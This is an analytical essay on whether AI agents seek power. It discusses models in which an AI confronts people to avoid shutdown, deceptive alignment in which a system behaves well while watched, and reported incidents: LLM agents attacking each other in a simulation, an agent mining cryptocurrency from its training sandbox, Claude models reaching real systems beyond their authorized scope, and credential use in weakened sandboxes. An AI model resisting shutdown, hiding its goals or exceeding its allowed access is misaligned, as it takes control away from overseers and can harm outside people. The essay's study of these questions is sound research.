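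Getting rid of the machines works only if the town can see that they are gone and the agent can't quickly rebuild them. If the town couldn't tell, the agent would do better to keep them whether the town shared or not. The town would expect this and cut the agent off. The agent also has to need the town's electricity, because if it could still get 8 without it, it would keep the machines.

Even an agent that would never seize the land may have reason to dismantle its machines. Suppose the agent has no use for more than 6 units, but the town doesn't know this. If the town thinks there is a probability r that the agent would seize the land, sharing is worth 6 × (1 − r) to the town, so the town will cut the agent off if r is above one half. Like the observer of the first-move choice, the town has to predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do, but here a confident prediction that the agent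 will gather can lead the town to act against it.

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) summarizes a model by Saklakov with a similar feedback loop. At every step, people might shut down an agent under their control. The agent can remove this risk by confronting them, but it incurs a one-time penalty. If confrontation is worthwhile for the agent, people have reason to shut it down first, and that threat makes confrontation more attractive. Peaceful coexistence can be stable if confrontation isn't worthwhile.

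Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and has a 10% chance of being shut down after each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Without the threat of shutdown, the agent's rewards would be worth 10, so it should confront people if doing so sacrifices less than about 4.7 in reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold rises to about 91. A more patient agent, which has more to gain from early growth, will therefore also give up more reward to avoid shutdown.

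### Sharing power and looking beyond Earth

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would agree to any other toppings one of them suggested. Each person can therefore get any pizza with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once.

Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, someone who wants anchovies can be sure of getting them only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

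Energy is more clearly rivalrous, because two agents can't use the same joule. But they have less reason to fight over it if one can easily get it elsewhere. Potapov argues that many discussions of conflict with AI treat Earth as the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild temperatures, and there is far more matter and energy beyond Earth. An AI system could cooperate with people while it still depended on their factories for precision parts, and build its own industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars.

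In Saklakov's model, this would give the system more to lose from early confrontation, since a conflict could cut it off from the factories it needed. As its industry moved away from Earth, the probability of shutdown would fall, and so would the benefit of confrontation. Potapov argues this qualitatively and doesn't calculate the size of either effect. He also notes that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that an AI system may be unable to prove it won't exploit a chance to take over.

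The argument gives a stronger reason for peace at the beginning than later on. In Saklakov's model, the only benefit of confrontation is safety from shutdown, so an agent that no longer faces this risk has no motive for conflict. A paperclip maker that still had a use for Earth's matter would have a motive, and it would have less to lose from conflict once it no longer needed human factories. Potapov accepts that how an AI system treated people after becoming independent would still depend on its goals.

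## From optimal policies to trained systems

In every model so far, someone specifies what the agent wants and then works out the best policy for getting it. Engineers instead build AI systems by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, until it does well on the tasks they give it. They can't simply inspect the trained network to find its goals, and it may not have any. Turner and colleagues left extending their theorems to such systems for future work.

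### How good a system has to be

One argument that these results are relevant to trained systems doesn't require the systems to be optimal. Suppose a delivery robot can deliver 20 parcels on one battery charge, or 200 a week if it recharges whenever it needs to. The best score for any policy that never gathers energy, V(¬X), is then 20. A robot that delivers 150 parcels a week is well short of optimal, but it must be recharging. In general, any system that scores above V(¬X) is following a policy in X, however it acquired that policy.

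The argument is much weaker when the resource makes little difference. If a spare battery would raise the best possible score from 200 to 201, a robot that scores 199 may or may not have fetched one. Optimal policies are therefore a better guide to whether a trained system will acquire a resource when that resource makes a large difference to the task.

The reasoning can also apply to a robot that nobody has measured. If people can work out that it would deliver more parcels by staying switched on, a robot that plans better than people can presumably work this out too. But that assumes its goal is to deliver parcels, and a high score in the warehouse doesn't show what it would do elsewhere.

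### What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, which produce numerical rewards. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The algorithm uses the reward to change the network, but the network may never receive the reward as an input.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for going to the kitchen and 10 for going to the cellar, and at first it picks the cellar once in every hundred tries. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of missing the cellar in its first hundred tries, and each rewarded trip to the kitchen makes another more likely. The optimal policy for this reward function goes to the cellar, but the trained robot may go to the kitchen forever. Some algorithms provably find the optimal policy eventually if they store a separate entry for every state and keep trying every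 action, but engineers have no such guarantee for large neural networks.

Turner came to reject the original presentation of the theorems for roughly this reason. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the informal 2019 account of the theorems, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and would probably harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't absorbed a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner and Tadepalli summarize that essay's argument in a footnote, saying that reward shapes how a network will behave in new situations, but nothing ensures that the network will keep pursuing reward there.

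This criticism doesn't refute the theorems, since they aren't about training. They might still apply to a trained system that plans toward its own goals, because one could then count those goals instead of the designers' reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may well work like this, and that training it with different rewards would give it different internal goals. But a trained system may not have anything worth calling a goal. Thorstad notes that arguments about what agents will pursue often assume that artificial agents optimize goals, which may not be obvious.

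### Retargetable training

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper was the first attempt to move beyond optimal policies. Its central idea is *retargetability*. A procedure that turns settings into decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a fixed rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. The count described earlier for shuffled rewards then applies to the settings.

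The settings can be something other than rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a program plays Pac-Man and its only setting is a number from 1 to 6. At 1 it walks into the ghost and dies, and at any other number it survives. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The program has no utility function and doesn't plan. If it died at every number from 1 to 5, no rearrangement of the numbers could turn all five fatal settings into surviving ones, because only one setting survives, so the program wouldn't be retargetable toward survival.

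The count follows easily from retargetability. It is harder to establish whether real training procedures are retargetable. For these procedures, the setting is the reward function that engineers choose, and the decision is what the trained policy does. Retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, even though the resulting policy is what would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli look at this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts in a room with a key, and a sword lies in a later room. Suppose, to simplify their example, that the player can finish with only one item. If training produces a player that stays for the key because the key is worth more, swapping the two values should produce one that leaves for the sword. But this works only if the algorithm can find the sword. DQN (2015) explored too poorly to train a player that left the first room, so no choice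 of rewards for items elsewhere could make its player leave. Go-Explore (2021) explores far more of the game and records how to return to places it has reached, so changing the rewards can lead its players to many more outcomes.

From this, Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train systems to do many different things. They thought the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were harmless because, whatever the reward, they weren't skilled enough to learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

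They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern. The system's goals may match what people want, or its training may not be retargetable. Rewards may steer only its immediate actions and not distant outcomes, although such a system would be less useful. Like the permutation counts, the result describes the whole range of possible settings and gives no probability for the one engineers pick.

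### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for the fact that engineers do choose. They start with the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. The reward function used in training is usually only one member of the set.

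In the video game CoinRun, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

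Suppose engineers train a robot in a warehouse and then send it to a new building. At the entrance it can shut down or enter one of three rooms, where it can stay. We can't tell from training how much reward each of these four outcomes has under the robot's goal. Krakovna and Kramar take any reward function that fits the training data and makes shutting down best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms. The new function still fits the training data, but now the robot stays on. Since there are three rooms to swap with, at least three times as many arrangements of the rewards favour staying on as favour shutting down. With n places where the agent could stay, the share of arrangements that favour staying on is at least n/(n + 1), as at the fork.

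The swap works because shutdown pays its reward only once, whereas a room pays at every step the robot spends there. Turner and colleagues had let an agent that shut down go on collecting the same reward forever. The change matters a great deal, as some invented rewards show. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's reward:

| Rewards shuffled among shutdown and the three rooms | Arrangements in which the robot shuts down |
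|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | 0 of 24 |
| 100, 6, 3, 0 | 6 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 24 of 24 |

In the first row, even a shutdown worth 10 is worse than a room that pays 6 at every step. In the last row, every room costs the robot something at each step, so it is always better off switching itself off. Krakovna and Kramar rule out such cases by assuming that no reward is negative. Their full list of assumptions is:

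- the agent learns a goal during training
- the goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely
- there are finitely many states and actions
- rewards are never negative
- the discount factor is high
- the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The proof also seems to require that the robot couldn't reach the new building from the warehouse during training. If it could have gone there but never did, a reward function that put an enormous reward in one of the new rooms would make its work in the warehouse suboptimal. That function would no longer fit the training data, so rewards in the new building couldn't be swapped freely.

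The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept, and the CoinRun result is evidence against it. Most reward functions that fit the training levels give unrelated rewards to places in the new ones, so an agent with a randomly drawn reward function would usually head for some arbitrary spot. The real agent ran to the end of the level, which was wrong but a simple continuation of what it had been doing. To make a prediction about shutdown, we would need to know which continuations training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from the number of available rooms.

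### Whether training fills the gap well or badly

Thorstad expects broad training to teach systems the intended goals fairly well. He accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. When keys were plentiful, one agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and he thinks serious errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

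*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason not to rely on such answers. A capable system with goals its designers didn't intend would behave as they wished while it expected them to penalize anything else. This behaviour would earn high reward, so training would strengthen the goals that led to it. Once the system recognized that training was over, it might seek power more openly. The paper presents part of this as speculation. Still, a system with good values and one that was waiting would both refuse politely, so we can't tell them apart by their answers.

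Neither theorem about training settled this question. Gallow and Tarsney later returned to agents with random goals and left training out of their models. Tarsney says he isn't defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. Meanwhile, language models became good enough to act as agents, so researchers could put them in situations with resources to take and see what they did.

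### Language models in a world of scarce energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Their agents were eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. An agent gained 50 units by stepping onto an energy source. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

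In the runs with a single agent, GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400. The agent was told that running out of energy meant death but not when the simulation would end, so the prompt may have encouraged this gathering. In a later run with many agents, those based on GPT-4.1-mini mostly settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

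To test the effects of scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They ran the test once with the standard prompt and once with an added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that the route crossed poison that would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite the poison |
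|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy in 83% of its trials with the standard prompt, although it could not replace that energy. When the path to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time.

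Masumori and Ikegami see these results as evidence of survival instincts. They also write that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials for each figure. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks spread at random over twelve trials would still split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

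The setting also suggested the behaviour. Each agent's prompt included the option to "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, and the form the agent had to fill in at every step had a line for naming a target. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, but the prompt still listed attacking as an option.

Even a reliable survival instinct would differ from instrumental convergence. An agent with no final goal can't be seeking energy as a means to one. In the treasure test the agents did have a goal, but refusing to cross the poison brought them no closer to it. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to training on human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. A model that avoids death because people in its training data do so may behave like an agent that needs to survive to finish a task, but it may keep avoiding death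 when survival no longer helps.

### Computing power and access taken by real systems

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME, describes a case outside a game. ROME's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, running many tasks at once, each in its own *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The developers report that the agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors meant for training.

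Mining turns computing power into money, and both are on Omohundro's list of things that almost any agent could use. But we can't tell from the incident what the money was for. The agent may have mined to pay for something that would help with its tasks, which would be resource acquisition of the kind Omohundro predicted. Or it may have been repeating something that people often do with spare processors, in which case its behaviour only looked like what he predicted. We also can't tell from a single case how common such behaviour is.

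Tests of hacking ability have produced more incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems without authorization. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left the test environment connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

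Many of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the four cases among them don't give a failure rate. The four cases are also weak evidence about goals, because the models were doing a task that called for breaking into computers and had been misinformed about who owned those computers.

The misunderstanding was less complete in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. The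 task again called for intrusion, but only within the simulated network.

Access to a computer system is a resource, and a model that takes it to finish a task is pursuing an instrumental goal. The first-move choice is about gathering resources, or keeping the power to gather them, before the agent has any particular use for them, which is more far-sighted.

### How far the rate can move

The clearest measurements come from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could reach credentials and files from outside. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,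 Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reported the improvement.

A weakened sandbox makes this behaviour more likely, so the 39% rate is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do the same in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. The credentials would have been equally useful to all three models, so counting the options they opened up would give the same prediction for each. Yet the rate for Mythos 5.2 was about a thirteenth of the rate for Mythos 5. Something in how Anthropic trained or otherwise changed the model accounts for most of that difference.

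Lower ability doesn't explain the drop. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, and it found 89.6% of the 1,829 known software flaws in a test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The drop is compatible with Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture that better training methods can produce power-seeking under most reward settings, because Anthropic could look for a setting where they don't. But the drop does mean that a more capable model won't always take more.

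Even if an agent had only a 3.1% chance of taking something in each of 20 independent situations like those in the test, it would have about a 47% chance of doing so at least once. With a 39% chance in each situation, it would almost certainly do so at least once.

The low rate may also be partly due to the model suspecting a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that leaves credentials alone because it suspects a test might take them when it doesn't. The 3.1% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement comes instead from the model leaving credentials alone because they aren't its to use, which it would do whether or not it suspected a test.
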